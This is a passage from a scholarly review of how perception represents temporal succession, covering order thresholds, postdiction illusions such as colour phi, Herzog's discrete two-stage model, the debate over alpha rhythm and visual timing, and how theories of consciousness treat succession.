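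In 1961 the American psychologists Ira Hirsh and Carl Sherrick asked people which of two events had come first. People gave the right order 75 per cent of the time when the events were 20 milliseconds apart, and the figure was much the same for sight, hearing and touch, as White (2018) reports in *Is conscious perception a series of discrete temporal frames?* This suggested a single mechanism behind all the senses. But the 20-millisecond figure depends on the choice of 75 per cent as the threshold. Accuracy rose steadily with the gap, and White notes that a threshold of 90 per cent would have given 40 milliseconds. *Time Slices* (Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski, 2016) reports that practice at judging order in one sense does not carry over to another, which is evidence against a shared mechanism.

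The table compares typical figures for noticing that there are two events, from Herzog and colleagues, with figures for judging their order, from experiments by Fink and colleagues that White describes.

| Events | Task | Shortest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two clicks | Notice that there are two | 1–3 ms |
| Two taps on the skin | Notice that there are two | about 10 ms |
| Two flashes | Notice that there are two | about 25 ms |
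| Two tones of different pitch | Say which came first | 31 ms |
| Identical flashes in different places | Say which came first | 47 ms |
| Two clicks, one at each ear | Say which came first | 58 ms |
| Flashes of different colours in one place | Say which came first | 107 ms |

Even these ranges understate how much the results vary. White's survey includes order thresholds below 5 milliseconds and others well above 100, and no value stands out.

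At some gaps, a listener can tell that there were two sounds but not which came first. Comparing the two tasks is slightly unfair, because listeners can be asked to detect a gap between identical clicks, but judging order requires sounds that differ. Even so, if a high tone follows a low one by 10 milliseconds, the listener may notice that they did not start together and still have to guess the order.

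Consider a listener who can tell that a low tone and a high tone were not simultaneous, but not which came first. She may have had two experiences in the same order as the tones. In that case she had a succession of experiences without hearing the high tone follow the low one, and an experimenter could produce James's case at will. But she may instead have had one experience that presented the two tones as not quite simultaneous and in no definite order, and her answers would be the same. The results count against the theory that James found too crude only on the first description, since her sensations would then have come in the right order without her knowing what it was.

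The brain can also use a difference in time without producing an experience of succession. A sound from the left reaches the left ear some microseconds before the right, and we hear one sound on the left. White reports that we don't hear two sounds until the difference reaches about 5 milliseconds. In vision, Herzog and colleagues mention that a difference of 3 milliseconds between two stimuli is enough for people to see movement. In both cases, people experience the order of the stimuli as a location or a movement.

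Some psychologists have used thresholds to estimate the length of "frames", short periods into which perception supposedly divides time. If everything within a frame seems simultaneous, then no frame can be longer than the shortest gap people notice. White cites studies that put this gap under 6 milliseconds in sight, hearing and touch, whereas most proposed frames last between 30 and 200 milliseconds. A defender of frames could say that an unchanging frame contains the information that one click came 5 milliseconds after another. White thinks the frame theory has to take this form to survive. But then thresholds can't be used to measure how long a frame lasts. Herzog and colleagues, who believe in discrete percepts, agree that such tasks measure how finely unconscious processes can separate events, not how long an experience lasts.

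### When a later event changes an earlier one

Experiments on postdiction look more promising, because in them a later stimulus changes how an earlier one seems to have been. In 1976 Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau studied an illusion now known as colour phi. A green disc appears briefly, the screen goes blank, and a red disc appears a little to one side, all in about 350 milliseconds. People report one disc that moves across and turns from green to red about halfway. Until the red disc appeared, the brain had no information about the direction of the movement or the second colour.

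The cutaneous rabbit, which Frank Geldard and Carl Sherrick described in 1972, is a similar illusion of touch. A device delivers five taps of 2 milliseconds each near the wrist, then five at a second place farther up the arm, and five more at a third. People feel the taps move up the arm in roughly equal steps, as if a small rabbit were hopping along it. If the device stops after the first five, they feel all five at the wrist. So where people feel the second tap depends on later taps.

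The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Daniel Dennett with bringing such experiments to philosophers' attention, partly through a 1992 paper with the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne. Dennett and Kinsbourne distinguished two explanations. On the "Orwellian" one, the observer first sees two still discs, but her memory is rewritten so quickly that she recalls one moving disc. She would then have had a succession of experiences that she later took for an experience of movement. On the "Stalinesque" one, the brain delays her experience until it has information about both discs, and she only ever sees one moving disc. On this account she did experience movement, slightly late.

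Dennett and Kinsbourne argued that at this timescale there is no real difference between the two. They thought that insisting on a difference means imagining a place in the brain where consciousness happens, with a sharp line between what has arrived there and what has not. They have a strong case that reports cannot settle the matter, since the observer sincerely says the same thing either way. But concluding that there is no fact to settle requires the further premise that a person cannot have even a brief experience that leaves no trace in memory or behaviour. The illusions give someone who rejects that premise no reason to change her mind.

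Rick Grush offers a third explanation, based on his model of a brain that keeps correcting its estimate of the recent past. Before the red disc arrives, the observer experiences a still green disc. Afterwards she experiences a disc that has just moved and changed colour. On this account she perceives the movement rather than misremembering it, and her brain does not need to wait for the red disc before producing an experience. But her two experiences conflict about the same fifth of a second, and she never notices. To explain this, Grush has to add that the earlier experience leaves too little trace for her to compare the two, which is as hard to test as the Orwellian story.

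An extensional theorist cannot easily accept such revisions, because nothing can alter a part of an experience that is already over. Dainton prefers to say that experience lags behind the stimuli, and begins only after the brain has settled what happened. If the taps in the rabbit come every 50 milliseconds, the delay would have to be at least 200 milliseconds, because the second tap at the wrist comes that long before the first tap at the next place. People can react to a tap faster than this, but Herzog and colleagues would reply that the delay is still possible, because unconscious processing can guide a reaction before the person experiences the tap.

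Phillips thinks that the choice between delay and revision depends on the mistaken assumption that what someone experiences at each moment must already be settled by that moment. On his view, the observer's experience during the blank screen is a phase of a longer, more basic experience of a disc moving and changing colour, so there is no earlier experience of a still disc to revise. But if a computer randomly determines at the last instant whether to show the red disc, two observers' brains could be in exactly the same state up to that instant, and Phillips would have to allow that the observers were already having different experiences. He can accept this, since his comparison with waltzing allows for it, but anyone who thinks that the brain's state at a moment fixes the experience at that moment will find it unbelievable.

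Hoerl doubts that the Orwellian and Stalinesque explanations describe the illusion correctly. In ordinary apparent movement, he says, observers have an impression of movement but no impression of anything midway between the two places. If so, the brain does not have to make up a moving object, early or late. This is plausible for a single jumping spot but harder to extend to colour phi, in which people say that the disc changes colour midway, and so seem to have some impression of a disc there.

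### Fusion and long windows

Michael Herzog's group in Lausanne thinks postdiction points to a general fact about consciousness. Their simplest evidence is feature fusion. If a green disc immediately replaces a red one, people see a single yellow disc. The group often uses verniers, pairs of vertical bars in which the lower bar sits slightly to the left or right of the upper one. They show a vernier shifted one way for 30 milliseconds, then one shifted the other way for another 30. Observers see one vernier, with a shift that combines the two.

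Before the main test, the experimenters adjusted the shifts until observers reported each direction equally often. They applied a magnetic pulse over the back of the head, which briefly disturbs the brain activity beneath it. The pulse could bias the reports towards one vernier or the other, depending on its timing, up to 400 milliseconds after the verniers appeared. Herzog and colleagues conclude that the brain was still combining the two shifts at that point, and that observers had therefore not yet consciously seen the result.

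The pulse shows that whatever determines the observer's answer remains open to interference for that long. It is less clear whether she had seen anything before then. She might have seen a fused vernier after 150 milliseconds, and the pulse might have altered her memory of it before she answered. Observers only had to choose left or right, so their answers can't rule out this Orwellian explanation.

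Another of the group's methods, sequential metacontrast, stretches the effect over a longer time. A central line appears, then a line on each side of it, then more pairs, each farther out than the last. People see two streams of lines moving outwards but not the central line, because the later lines mask it. If the lower half of the central line is shifted, the whole stream seems to have that shift, even though the other lines are straight. If a later line in the stream has the opposite shift, the two shifts cancel out, and people can't report either one separately.

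Leila Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues (2019) presented shifts at 0, 290 and 450 milliseconds, in a study summarised by Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog in *Temporal windows of unconscious processing cannot easily be disrupted* (2024). The shift at 290 merged with the one at 0, but people could report the one at 450 separately, although it came only 160 milliseconds after the shift at 290. *Spatiotemporal feature integration within discrete time windows provides evidence for discrete perception* (2018) reports the same pattern for shifts at 330 and 490 milliseconds. If merging depended only on closeness in time, the shifts at 290 and 450 should have merged more readily than those at 0 and 290. The group infers that a processing window opens when the stream begins and closes after about 450 milliseconds, and that shifts on the same side of that boundary can merge.

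### The two-stage model

To explain such results, Herzog and colleagues propose that perception has two stages. In the first, the brain analyses stimuli unconsciously and almost continuously, with fine resolution in time. It registers features such as colour and shape, and it labels the object with temporal features such as its duration. In the second, once the analysis settles into a stable state, all the features become conscious at once. The percept of a line shown for 50 milliseconds includes the information that the line lasted 50 milliseconds, but the experience itself may have a different duration. Similarly, someone can tell a friend in one sentence that she spent three days in Tuscany and four in Venice. Percepts occur at irregular intervals because difficult scenes take longer to work out.

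In the model, conscious episodes are discrete, but a single percept can represent one thing as following another. The model is therefore a version of the retentional account, and each percept represents events from the previous several hundred milliseconds. Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci (2026), in *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli*, accept the description "discrete retentional". The model leaves open whether there are gaps in consciousness. Herzog and colleagues allow that one percept might persist until the next arrives or last only a moment, with nothing in between, and they think no experiment can determine which.

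In 2024, Vogelsang and colleagues tried to interrupt the window. Neither a flash before the stream (16 people) nor a large ring that appeared while the stream was moving (8 people) changed whether the later shifts merged. In a third experiment (12 people), they left three lines out of the stream, creating a gap that earlier work had shown stops shifts on either side from merging. People could still report a final shift at about half a second, as they could without the gap. The group concluded that the gap prevents merging but leaves the window open, so things in the same window need not combine. This conclusion rests on finding no reliable difference in small groups. The researchers chose those sample sizes because the basic effect is large, but the experiments could have missed a partial disruption.

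The flash experiment makes it harder to extend the model to consciousness as a whole. If a single window covered everything a person saw, the flash should have opened one, and the stream would have begun partway through it. Instead, the stream seems to have opened its own window, though the experimenters note that the flash might have produced a window of a different length. It is also not obvious that the percept comes only after integration. In *Investigating the relationship between subjective perception and unconscious feature integration*, Vogelsang, Menétrey and colleagues (2024) report that observers who group the lines differently also merge the shifts differently, and they consider the possibility that how people perceive the display influences the integration that was supposed to come first.

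Menétrey and colleagues looked for the two stages in the brain's electrical activity. Eighteen people watched a stream lasting 271 milliseconds. When one line was shifted, they reported the direction correctly 70 per cent of the time. When two lines had opposite shifts, they scored 47 per cent, which is chance. But a program trained on the recordings could distinguish trials with two opposite shifts from trials with none, and trials with an early second shift from trials with a late one. The activity that carried this information was strongest at the back of the head and began about 200 milliseconds after each shift. Another pattern, farther forward, replaced it at about 370 milliseconds. This later pattern also distinguished correct from incorrect reports when there was only one shift.

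The brain therefore kept a record of a succession that the people could not report. The paper takes the early activity to be unconscious and the change of pattern to mark the transition towards the integrated percept. It acknowledges that chance performance could mean that people saw a straight line, or that on each trial they saw only one of the two shifts, sometimes the earlier and sometimes the later. It adds that the later pattern might reflect a decision and not the experience, and that brain activity at a certain time does not have to produce an experience at that time. The recordings fit two possibilities. If the early activity was unconscious, these people had neither a succession of experiences of the two shifts nor an experience of their succession. If it was conscious and immediately forgotten, they had a succession of experiences without an experience of succession.

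### Fekete's critique and the reply

*In the interest of saving time*, by Fekete, Van de Cruys and colleagues, accepts that perception is postdictive but denies that this makes it discrete. The brain could integrate signals within a continuously sliding window, so that its processing of each event takes account of what came shortly before and after. The paper cites a model of this kind that lags behind events by about a tenth of a second. Discreteness doesn't even help explain why, in colour phi, the disc's position seems to change smoothly while its colour jumps.

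Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog (2019), in *Building perception block by block*, reply that a sliding window would produce percepts that observers don't have. As the window moves forward, it contains only the first disc, then both discs, then only the second. The observer would therefore see a still disc, then a movement, then another still disc, but she sees a single disc that moves.

This argument works against a window whose output is simply whatever it contains at the time, but not against the kind of model that Fekete and colleagues cite, which uses later signals to estimate what was happening a moment ago. When such a model estimates where the disc was at the start, it already has the signal from the second disc, so it can produce one continuous course of events. The shift at 290 milliseconds is better evidence against a sliding window, because it merged with the more distant of its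 two neighbours. A steadily sliding window would not produce this bias towards the start of the stream unless something about the stream itself set the boundary.

Fekete and colleagues also object to the idea that one brain state could underlie the whole experience of colour phi. In that case, they say, either we don't experience the disc in different places at different times, or our experience changes while the brain does not. If the experience changes, the brain must pass through a series of states. With ten positions along the path, it would have to switch states about 29 times a second. To test whether it could, they used recordings from the primary visual area of an awake monkey to predict how that area would respond to a signal that switched abruptly. At 2 switches a second, the predicted response also changed in clear steps. At 20 a second, it varied smoothly, without steps. The prediction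 assumes that the area responds in a simple, proportional way, which they acknowledge may not be accurate.

Doerig and colleagues answer that a single brain state encodes the whole movement, and that different movements correspond to different states. Changes in what we experience do depend on the brain, but the brain state doesn't have to change in step with the disc. This is the same dispute as the one between retentional and extensional theorists. The monkey data bear on it only if each place the disc seems to pass through requires its own brain state, which anyone who separates the vehicle (the brain state) from its content (what it represents) can deny.

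This answer, however, leads Doerig and colleagues to say that the experience of movement only seems to extend in time. They place themselves close to illusionism, the view that the felt qualities of experience do not exist as we suppose. A retentional theorist needn't go so far, since she thinks a brief experience really can present an extended movement. Rufin VanRullen, whose work supports much shorter perceptual cycles, accepts that perception is discrete but suggested in a review for Inference that at least three successive stages lead to a conscious percept.

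### White's review of frames

White's 2018 review covers the wider family of theories on which perception comes in frames of less than a second. Most of the evidence he examined came from effects specific to one process or one sense. For example, people who watch a spoked disc turn under steady light sometimes see it reverse, most often when about ten spokes pass each second. Some researchers took this as evidence that vision takes about ten snapshots a second. But White points out that people saw the reversal on at most 30 per cent of trials, and only after watching for about 15 seconds. With two discs in view, one could seem to reverse while the other did not. It is hard to see why frames that run all the time and cover the whole scene would produce these results.

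Other evidence was statistically weak. Some researchers had found regular peaks in people's reaction times, about 30 milliseconds apart, and inferred a unit of that length. In 1974 the psychologist Piet Vroon generated 1,200 random numbers from a smooth distribution and sorted them into bins 30 milliseconds wide. He obtained clear peaks at about 45 and 90 milliseconds, so such peaks can appear without any underlying unit.

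White also describes two results that count against frames. Robert Efron and David Lee lit a rotating line with a flashing lamp. Each flash leaves an image that lingers for a moment, so people see several lines at once. If frames had a fixed length, the number of lines should change in steps as the flashes speed up, but it changed smoothly. Vincent Di Lollo and a colleague showed 24 dots on a grid of 25 positions, spread over three brief flashes, and asked people to find the empty position. They varied the length of the first flash but kept the pauses between flashes the same. If people can combine the dots only when the flashes fall within one frame, the length of the first flash should not matter. But the longer it lasted, the more often people chose a position that one of its dots had occupied, because the image lingers for less time after a longer flash.

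White concludes that nobody has refuted the frame theory, that no evidence clearly supports it, and that it is not clear what evidence would. His two counterexamples are evidence against frames with a fixed length and no internal order. The percepts of the two-stage model have neither property, so neither counterexample applies to them, but his question about waiting still does. If information has to wait in a store until the next update, something must make the same information unconscious in the store and conscious in the frame. Herzog's group answers that only stable states of the brain are conscious. This narrows the question to how the brain distinguishes stable states from the rest, which they acknowledge nobody has yet shown.

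### Motion silencing

In 2011 Jordan Suchow and George Alvarez described an illusion that separates changing experiences from experiences of change. People fix their eyes on the centre of a ring of dots whose colours keep changing. The changes are obvious while the ring is still, but when it starts to turn, the dots seem to stop changing, although they change just as fast as before. The illusion also occurs with changes in brightness, size and shape, and even when people attend to the dots and know that they are changing. People can still judge correctly what a dot looks like now.

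The philosopher Sebastian Watzl used the illusion to argue against Phillips and others who hold that experience shares the temporal structure of what it presents. If an observer correctly sees a dot as green and a little later correctly sees it as blue, her experience has changed, but in the illusion she does not experience the dot changing. Watzl concluded that the changes we experience are not closely connected with the changes in our experience.

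Phillips replied that the illusion is not a counterexample to his claim, which is that experience has whatever temporal properties it seems to present. To refute this, Watzl needs an experience that seems to present a temporal property it lacks. The illusion is the reverse case, a change in experience that isn't experienced as change, and James's sentence already allows for it.

Watzl's argument is harder to answer if the dots positively seem to stay the same colour, and observers do describe them as having stopped changing. The experience then presents a constant colour while it changes from an experience of green to an experience of blue. But the evidence for this change is that people correctly judge a dot's present colour when asked. Their answers show that they have up-to-date information about the colour, but leave open whether their experience was changing with it before the question.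 A defender of Phillips could also say that while the ring turns, the observer sees each dot's colour only roughly, as she does the second hand's position.

The illusion also bears on the argument from the two clock hands, which relied on how far each hand turns within one specious present. The dots change visibly within that time, since people easily see the change when the ring is still. So a visible difference within one specious present is not enough for seeing a change. Suchow and Alvarez suggested that the detectors for change each cover a particular place in the visual field, and that a moving dot passes each one too quickly for it to register much of the change.

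## Brain rhythms and recordings of lasting experiences

People's reports about flashes and taps don't show when their experiences begin and end. Brain recordings might show this better, because some of them track the brain's activity millisecond by millisecond. Researchers have looked for signs of discrete experience in the brain's rhythms, and for signs of lasting experience in its activity while someone looks at an unchanging picture.

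### Perceptual cycles

The alpha rhythm is a fluctuation in the brain's electrical activity that repeats about ten times a second and is strongest at the back of the head. In 2003 the neuroscientists Rufin VanRullen and Christof Koch revived the old idea that perception takes place in discrete periods, and suggested that brain rhythms could set their timing. In the simplest version, the visual system treats everything that arrives within one cycle as a unit. In later reviews VanRullen called these periods perceptual cycles, and distinguished a rhythm of about ten cycles a second in vision from one of about seven a second in attention. Researchers have had more trouble finding such cycles in hearing, so the proposal has less support as an account of how we hear one note follow another.

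People often miss very faint flashes. According to *The alpha rhythm*, a review of how the rhythm arises and what it does, whether someone detects such a flash depends partly on when in the alpha cycle it arrives. The review treats alpha mainly as inhibition that suppresses activity in pulses.

Vision could therefore be better at some moments than at others without ever stopping. *Individual alpha frequency appears unrelated to the latency of early visual responses* distinguishes two accounts. On the rhythmic account, the intensity of perception rises and falls with the cycle. On the discrete account, the rhythm divides events into separate units. Only the discrete account implies something like frames, and the paper reports that the evidence doesn't clearly favour either.

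### One flash or two

If flashes that fall within the same alpha cycle merge, people with a faster alpha rhythm should be able to tell two flashes from one at shorter gaps. Samaha and Postle (2015), in *The Speed of Alpha-Band Oscillations Predicts the Temporal Resolution of Visual Perception*, tested 23 people and excluded three who were close to guessing at every gap, leaving 20. On half the trials, participants saw two 40-millisecond flashes separated by 10 to 50 milliseconds. On the other half, they saw a single flash that lasted as long as the two flashes and the gap together, so they could not use total duration as a clue.

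People with faster alpha rhythms tended to need a shorter gap between the flashes. The correlation between alpha speed and gap length was −0.50 when the researchers measured alpha with participants' eyes closed, and −0.61 when they measured it just before the flashes. (A correlation of −1 would mean that a faster rhythm always went with a shorter gap, and 0 that the two were unrelated.) Alpha was also faster before correct answers than before wrong ones, by less than a tenth of a cycle per second.

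Samaha and Postle illustrate their explanation with two flashes separated by a gap of 30 milliseconds, so that the whole event lasts 110 milliseconds. Both flashes fit within a 110-millisecond cycle, but if the cycle lasts 85 milliseconds, the second flash runs over into the next one. This assumes that the first flash arrives at the start of a cycle, but in the experiment it could arrive at any point. The second flash begins 70 milliseconds after the first. If each cycle starts a new frame, the flashes will begin in different frames about 64 per cent of the time for a person with the 110-millisecond cycle and about 82 per cent for a person with the 85-millisecond cycle. Even a strict frame theory therefore predicts only that the person with the shorter cycle will see two flashes more often, and something other than frames could produce that difference.

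People who report one flash may have missed the other instead of merging the two. Samaha and Postle point out that one flash could arrive at a bad moment in the alpha cycle and go unseen. Because the two flashes in their study were identical, the researchers could not tell a merged pair from a missed flash. If people missed a flash, the alpha rhythm affected what they detected, and the result gives no reason to think that the rhythm groups events into single experiences.

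In a related illusion, people often see two flashes when a single flash is accompanied by two beeps, provided the beeps are close enough together. Cecere, Rees and Romei (2015), in *Individual Differences in Alpha Frequency Drive Crossmodal Illusory Perception*, measured how far apart the beeps could be for the illusion still to occur in each of 22 volunteers. This gap averaged about 100 milliseconds and correlated with the length of the person's alpha cycle (r = 0.70).

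### The dispute over the alpha link

Buergers and Noppeney (2022), in *The role of alpha oscillations in temporal binding*, found no such link. They tested 20 people over several days with one or two flashes, accompanied by zero, one or two sounds. They separated how well people could tell one flash from two from their bias toward either answer, since someone who says "two" whenever she is unsure will get many two-flash trials right without seeing any better. Neither a person's usual alpha frequency nor the frequency just before a trial affected accuracy or bias.

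In reply, Samaha and Romei's *Alpha-Band Frequency and Temporal Windows in Perception* combined 27 experiments on vision, or on vision and hearing together. Every experiment pointed in the predicted direction, and the average correlation was 0.46, with a likely range of 0.39 to 0.53, so alpha frequency accounts for about a fifth of the differences between people. When Samaha and Romei counted all 75 correlations separately, 27 of which came from Buergers and Noppeney, the average fell to 0.31.

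Samaha and Romei each worked on one of the 2015 studies they defend, and they acknowledge that a few unusually large effects may mean that some null results went unpublished. But they are right that Buergers and Noppeney's comparison between people is weak evidence against a link. If the true correlation is 0.46, a study of 20 people will fail to detect it almost half the time. The original study was just as small, and small studies that do find an effect tend to overestimate it. Buergers and Noppeney's comparison of trials within each person is harder to dismiss, because they collected data from each person over several days.

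Haarlem, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Individual peak alpha frequency correlates with visual temporal resolution*, repeated the 2015 experiment and confirmed only part of its result. They wrote in the preprint, *Alpha-band oscillations and visual temporal resolution*, that the link may be very small and may appear only with particular stimuli. The link did not extend to another standard measure, the flicker rate at which a light begins to look steady. Schoffelen, Pesci and Noppeney (2024), in *Alpha Oscillations and Temporal Binding Windows in Perception*, complained that researchers had analysed their data in very different ways and that many designs were open to more than one interpretation.

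Correlations can't show that the rhythm sets the limit, so some researchers have tried to change its speed. Santoni, Di Dona and colleagues, in *Bifocal alpha-band tACS modulates temporal sampling in visual perception* (2025), passed a weak alternating current through the scalps of 30 people while they judged flashes. The current alternated at each person's own alpha frequency, or two cycles a second faster or slower. The faster current made people better at telling two flashes from one and the slower current made them worse, but only for flashes on the right side of the visual field. The researchers did not analyse brain recordings made during the stimulation, and recordings made afterwards showed no change in alpha frequency. The claim that the current worked by changing the rhythm's speed is therefore an inference from how people performed.

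An experiment with longer intervals suggests a different explanation for the link. In *Alpha peak frequency affects visual performance beyond temporal resolution*, Menétrey, Roinishvili and colleagues (2024) tested 79 healthy people and 121 people with schizophrenia, who tend to have slower alpha rhythms. Participants judged the direction of a small shift between two bars. Sometimes a second pattern followed, making the shift harder to see. People with faster rhythms did better even when the second pattern came 150 milliseconds after the first, which is longer than an alpha cycle, and also when no second pattern appeared. If faster alpha goes with better vision in general, people with faster alpha should also be better at detecting a second flash, whether or not the rhythm divides perception into frames.

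The link between alpha frequency and visual timing was still unsettled in 2026. *No Evidence That Resting‐State Individual Alpha Frequency Represents a Mechanism* (2025) accepts the link for flashes but reports none for illusions in which motion shifts an object's apparent position. In *Individual alpha frequency predicts the sensitivity of time perception*, Morrow, Wilson and colleagues (2026) reported from 55 people that alpha frequency predicts how finely they can judge durations of up to 1.2 seconds, many times the length of a cycle. Some link between alpha frequency and fine timing in vision probably exists, but it is modest and varies with the task, and none of these experiments shows that each cycle produces a separate experience.

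### While a picture stays in view

Vishne, Gerber and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct ventral stream and prefrontal cortex representational dynamics*, asked which parts of the brain keep representing a picture for as long as it stays in view. They showed faces, watches, animals and other objects for 300, 900 or 1,500 milliseconds to ten epilepsy patients who had electrodes on the surface of the brain for medical reasons. The patients had to respond on a tenth of the trials, and the researchers left these out of the analysis so that the activity involved in responding would not affect the results.

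By 900 milliseconds after a picture appeared, activity at the average electrode had fallen by about 82 per cent from its peak, although the picture was still there. The pattern of activity across electrodes was much more stable. The researchers trained a program to tell from this pattern whether a patient was looking at a face or a watch. In the ventral temporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that helps us recognise things, the program's average score between 100 and 900 milliseconds was 99.8 out of 100, where guessing would give 50. In the occipital cortex, at the back of the head, it was 92.4. A program trained on the first moments of the response also worked on later ones, so the features of the pattern that distinguished a face from a watch stayed the same.

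In the prefrontal and parietal cortex, farther forward, the program succeeded only from about 150 to 600 milliseconds after the picture appeared, however long the picture stayed. The researchers had fewer electrodes there, but when they used equally few in the visual regions, information in those regions still lasted. They concluded that perception may depend on the sensory regions if it is sustained, and on the frontal and parietal regions if it consists of discrete updates.

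The ventral temporal pattern did not last exactly as long as the picture. Information about a 300-millisecond picture lasted about 450 milliseconds after the picture vanished, but for the two longer durations it lasted only about 230. The brain therefore carried information about a 900-millisecond picture for only about one and a half times as long as for a 300-millisecond one, though the picture was in view for three times as long. If experience lasted as long as this activity, that would be a problem for Phillips's claim that experience shares the relative durations of what it presents. But the end of the information can't be timed precisely, because it is defined as the point when the program can no longer beat chance, and the activity after the picture vanishes may be a trace rather than a continuing experience. Such a trace resembles the fading processes in James's theory, since it would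 overlap with the response to whatever came next.

In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories working with the proponents of two rival theories of consciousness, published a much larger test in *Nature*. The researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They measured brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, sensors that pick up the brain's magnetic field, or implanted electrodes. Responses in the occipital cortex and the side of the temporal cortex lasted longer when the image was shown for longer. Part of the frontal cortex also carried information about what people were seeing.

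One of the two theories predicted a burst of frontal activity when a picture appears and another when it disappears, but the researchers generally did not find the second burst. This also counts against using frontal bursts to time discrete experiences, because what the viewer sees changes as much when a face is replaced by a blank screen as when the face appears.

Both studies used pictures that people could easily see. Without a comparison between seen and unseen pictures, they can't show which part of the lasting activity, if any, the viewer's experience depends on. The experiment with lines whose shifts cancelled out gives a reason for caution, since a program could use activity at the back of the head to extract information that the viewers could not report.

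### From a succession in the brain to a felt succession

If future experiments confirmed that each alpha cycle produces one experience, someone watching a traffic light might see green in one cycle and red in the next. James objected to the theory he found "too crude" that states which come in order do not thereby make their order known, and the same objection would apply here. The cycles would explain why the viewer had an experience of green and then one of red. To explain why she saw the light change, we would also have to say what the second experience contained. A rhythm of ten cycles a second is compatible with an experience that presents only red, which would give her snapshots, and with one that presents red as having just replaced green, which would give her an experience of succession within a single cycle.

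The same argument applies to sustained activity. A brain state that lasts a second and a half does not by itself represent something as going on that long. In Vishne and colleagues' recordings, the features that identified a face were much the same after 800 milliseconds as after 200. If a patient's experience at each moment depended only on those features, nothing in it would present the face as having been there for a while. A retentional theorist therefore needs some other feature to indicate how much time has passed. The steady fall in the strength of the response is one candidate, and it would suit James's theory. An extensional theorist can say instead that the patient sees the face persist because her seeing persists too. This theorist must then assume that the successive phases of her seeing belong to one experience rather than to a series of similar ones.

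A lasting pattern also doesn't rule out discrete experiences. Herzog and colleagues compare their model to a digital watch, which counts the vibrations of a quartz crystal all the time but changes its display only once a minute. A viewer who looked at an unchanging face might likewise have just one percept for the whole second and a half. The score of 99.8 makes it unlikely that information about the face was ever missing from the ventral temporal cortex, unless the gaps were too brief for the method to detect. But that information might remain in the brain even while the person was not conscious of it.

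Those who infer discrete experiences from the alpha rhythm assume that a boundary between two cycles of processing is also a boundary between two experiences. Those who infer continuous experience from the lasting visual pattern assume that an experience lasts as long as the activity that carries its content. Both assumptions concern the vehicle, and each is reasonable if we have identified the right brain process, because an experience that consists in a brain process must happen when that process does. But during one second of looking at a face, the alpha rhythm goes through about ten cycles, the ventral temporal pattern holds steady, and the prefrontal pattern appears and fades once. The timing of the experience would therefore depend on which of these processes it consists in, and we can't tell from the recordings alone which of them, if any, is the experience.

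## How general theories of consciousness treat succession

A general theory of consciousness is meant to identify the brain process that an experience consists in, which we cannot do from brain recordings alone. Such a theory might also specify when a listener who hears C and then D has an experience of succession, and not just a succession of experiences. Most theorists began with other questions, though, such as why we see some briefly shown pictures and miss others.

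Kent and Wittmann (2021), in *Time consciousness*, argue that the leading theories describe functional moments when they should describe experienced moments. A functional moment lasts up to a few hundred milliseconds, is not conscious, and contains events that have no order. An experienced moment is conscious, lasts up to a few seconds, and contains events in order. For example, when we hear "Hey Jude" sung, we hear two separate words and also a single phrase.

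Kent and Wittmann rely on a review of eight neural theories, which found that integrated information theory, global workspace theory, recurrent processing theory and synchrony theory were all mainly concerned with roughly the first 100 to 300 milliseconds after a stimulus. They attribute this focus partly to experimental methods. In a typical experiment, researchers flash a picture, cover it with another, and ask whether the person saw it. This can show when something becomes conscious, but not what it is like to go on being conscious of it. Kent and Wittmann recommend adding experiments in which people simply wait through an empty interval.

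Kent and Wittmann's complaint is partly about length, and that part is open to doubt. The evidence for a present of two or three seconds includes the way we group metronome clicks, but Hoerl thinks we can learn little from this about how we perceive change. If Dainton is right that the specious present lasts half a second or less, 300 milliseconds is close. Kent and Wittmann also look for brain activity that lasts about as long as the experienced moment. They point out that brain activity really does take time, whereas nothing in the brain has to be red when we see red. This is true, but retentional theorists deny that the activity must last as long as the stretch of time it presents.

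Their better objection, which does not depend on length, applies to any theory that covers only when each thing becomes conscious. From such a theory we learn that the listener was conscious of C and then of D, which is James's succession of feelings. The theory leaves out the feeling of succession, which he called an additional fact.

### Workspace, feedback and slow rhythms

According to global workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain makes information about it widely available for report, memory and action. Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux, who developed the neural version of the theory, call the sudden spread of activity involved "ignition". They suggested that the stream of consciousness may be a series of "slow, global, and transiently stable cortical states". Kent and Wittmann object that a series of ignitions gives no basis for continuity. *The Temporally-Integrated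 Causality Landscape* argues that the theory does provide one, because workspace activity can outlast a stimulus by seconds while the brain keeps updating what is available.

Lasting activity would keep C available while D sounds, but it would not by itself present C as earlier. A workspace theorist could add that the listener experiences the succession when the information that D came after C is in the workspace. But someone who notices that an hour hand has moved also has information about order in her workspace, which she can report and act on, even though she did not see the hand move. The theorist therefore has to explain how perceived order differs from inferred order, and wide availability does not distinguish them.

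According to recurrent processing theory, we see something once signals from later visual areas return to earlier ones. Kent and Wittmann find the same short timescale in this theory, though they also cite Gerald Edelman, who thought returning signals might make the flux of sensation cohere over time. This has some promise because a returning signal about C could arrive during the brain's first response to D. But something would still have to mark which came first. Stern asked how we tell *rot* from *Tor* if all the sounds are present together, and his question applies to feedback as much as to any other way of bringing them together.

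The main exception, according to Kent and Wittmann, is the temporo-spatial theory of the neuroscientist Georg Northoff and his colleagues. It links consciousness to the brain's spontaneous activity, which continues without any stimulus, and to how closely that activity resembles itself at different times. Northoff and Zilio (2022) argue that a window of 100 to 300 milliseconds can explain how we take in a single thing, but not how successive contents are related over time.

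The theory covers rhythms from one cycle a second down to 0.0001 cycles a second, or one cycle about every two hours and 47 minutes. Slow rhythms may help to explain why a person's experiences over a morning seem to belong together, but an experience of succession covers a much shorter period. The theory also faces James's objection to the account he found "too crude", because it does not explain why anyone is aware of the order in which experience and brain activity unfold.

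According to Kent and Wittmann, predictive theories seem compatible with an extended present. These theories hold that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects itself when it is wrong. A prediction of the next note in a melody resembles what Husserl called protention, and Wiese's hierarchical version of Grush's model shows how slower levels could supply the context of a phrase. But predictive theories explain the experience of succession only if the brain also represents the recent past, as it does in Grush's model. They then become versions of the retentional account.

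### A "discrete succession of 'snapshots'"

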